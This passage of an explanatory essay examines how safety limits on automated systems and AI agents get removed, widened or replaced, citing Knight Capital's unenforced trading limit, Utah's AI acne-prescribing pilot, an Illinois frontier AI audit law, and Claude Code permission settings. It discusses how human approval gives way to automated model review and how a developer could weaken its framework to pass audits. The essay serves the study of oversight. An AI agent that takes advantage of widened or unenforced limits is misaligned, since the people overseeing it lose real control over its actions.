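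Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm relied on staff to watch its exposure on a monitoring system that sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. A payment agent's $5,000 limit would fail the same way if it existed only in a policy document or on a dashboard.

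The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the risk to its own money should have been a much stronger reason to connect the limit than any fine. Knight bore nearly all of the loss itself, which complicates the idea that companies neglect safeguards because other people bear the losses. People can ignore a loss they would have to pay for themselves if it has never happened before.

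Regulators can also plan how a limit will loosen. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

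This schedule lightens human review but does not relax the list of drugs, which is a written limit. The change comes after a set number of patients, not when the company wants it. If none of the first 500 patients receives a harmful prescription, the state can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That seems reasonable for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but it would be far too weak for a drug that could kill. Such a small trial is acceptable because the short list leaves out drugs that dangerous.

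The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. An audit might have found Knight's unconnected limit, since an outsider can discover that kind of fault by asking to see the limit block an order. But the law applies to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to every airline or hospital that uses one. If the auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the developer could respond by making the framework less demanding.

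### Which outcome is most common

The cases can be sorted by what happened to the limit.

| Case | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's brakes in Uber's test cars | Off while Uber's software drove, restored after the crash | Removed |
| Claude Code sessions without prompts | A quarter of interactive sessions in mid-2026 | Removed |
| Salesforce's ban on naming other products | A general instruction took its place | Removed |
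| Claude Code users' own rules | Half let some commands run without asking | Widened |
| Utah's acne pilot | Doctors check fewer prescriptions, but the drug list stays | Widened |
| Claude Code's default since August 2026 | A model reviews actions instead of the user | Human review replaced |

Until mid-2026, widening the limits was the most common outcome by number of people involved. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let commands through, while a quarter of sessions had no prompts at all. Replacing human review with an automatic check has probably become more common than either since then, because it is now the default for most new users. These figures come from one company's coding agent, and nobody seems to have counted how often airlines or hospitals loosen the limits on their agents.

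Most of this loosening affects human approval rather than deterministic gates, as one would expect if delay is the main complaint. The exceptions are Uber's brakes, Salesforce's ban and Garner Health's command lists. In each, people noticed a problem with the automatic limit, whether engineering work, unhappy customers or upkeep. Waymo, by contrast, still checks its learned driver separately and leads its American rivals. A gate that rarely refuses legitimate work and needs little maintenance therefore has a fair chance of surviving commercial pressure. Companies may also drop such gates without saying so, since they have little reason to announce it.

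Widening a limit is harder to notice than removing it. A rule that allows every Python program still appears in the settings as a rule, and a proof that the software enforces those settings remains valid. Knight's $2 million limit also still existed on the morning the firm lost $460 million. An auditor who only checks whether a limit exists would approve both the Python rule and Knight's limit. A better test is to propose an action the limit should stop and see whether anything stops it.
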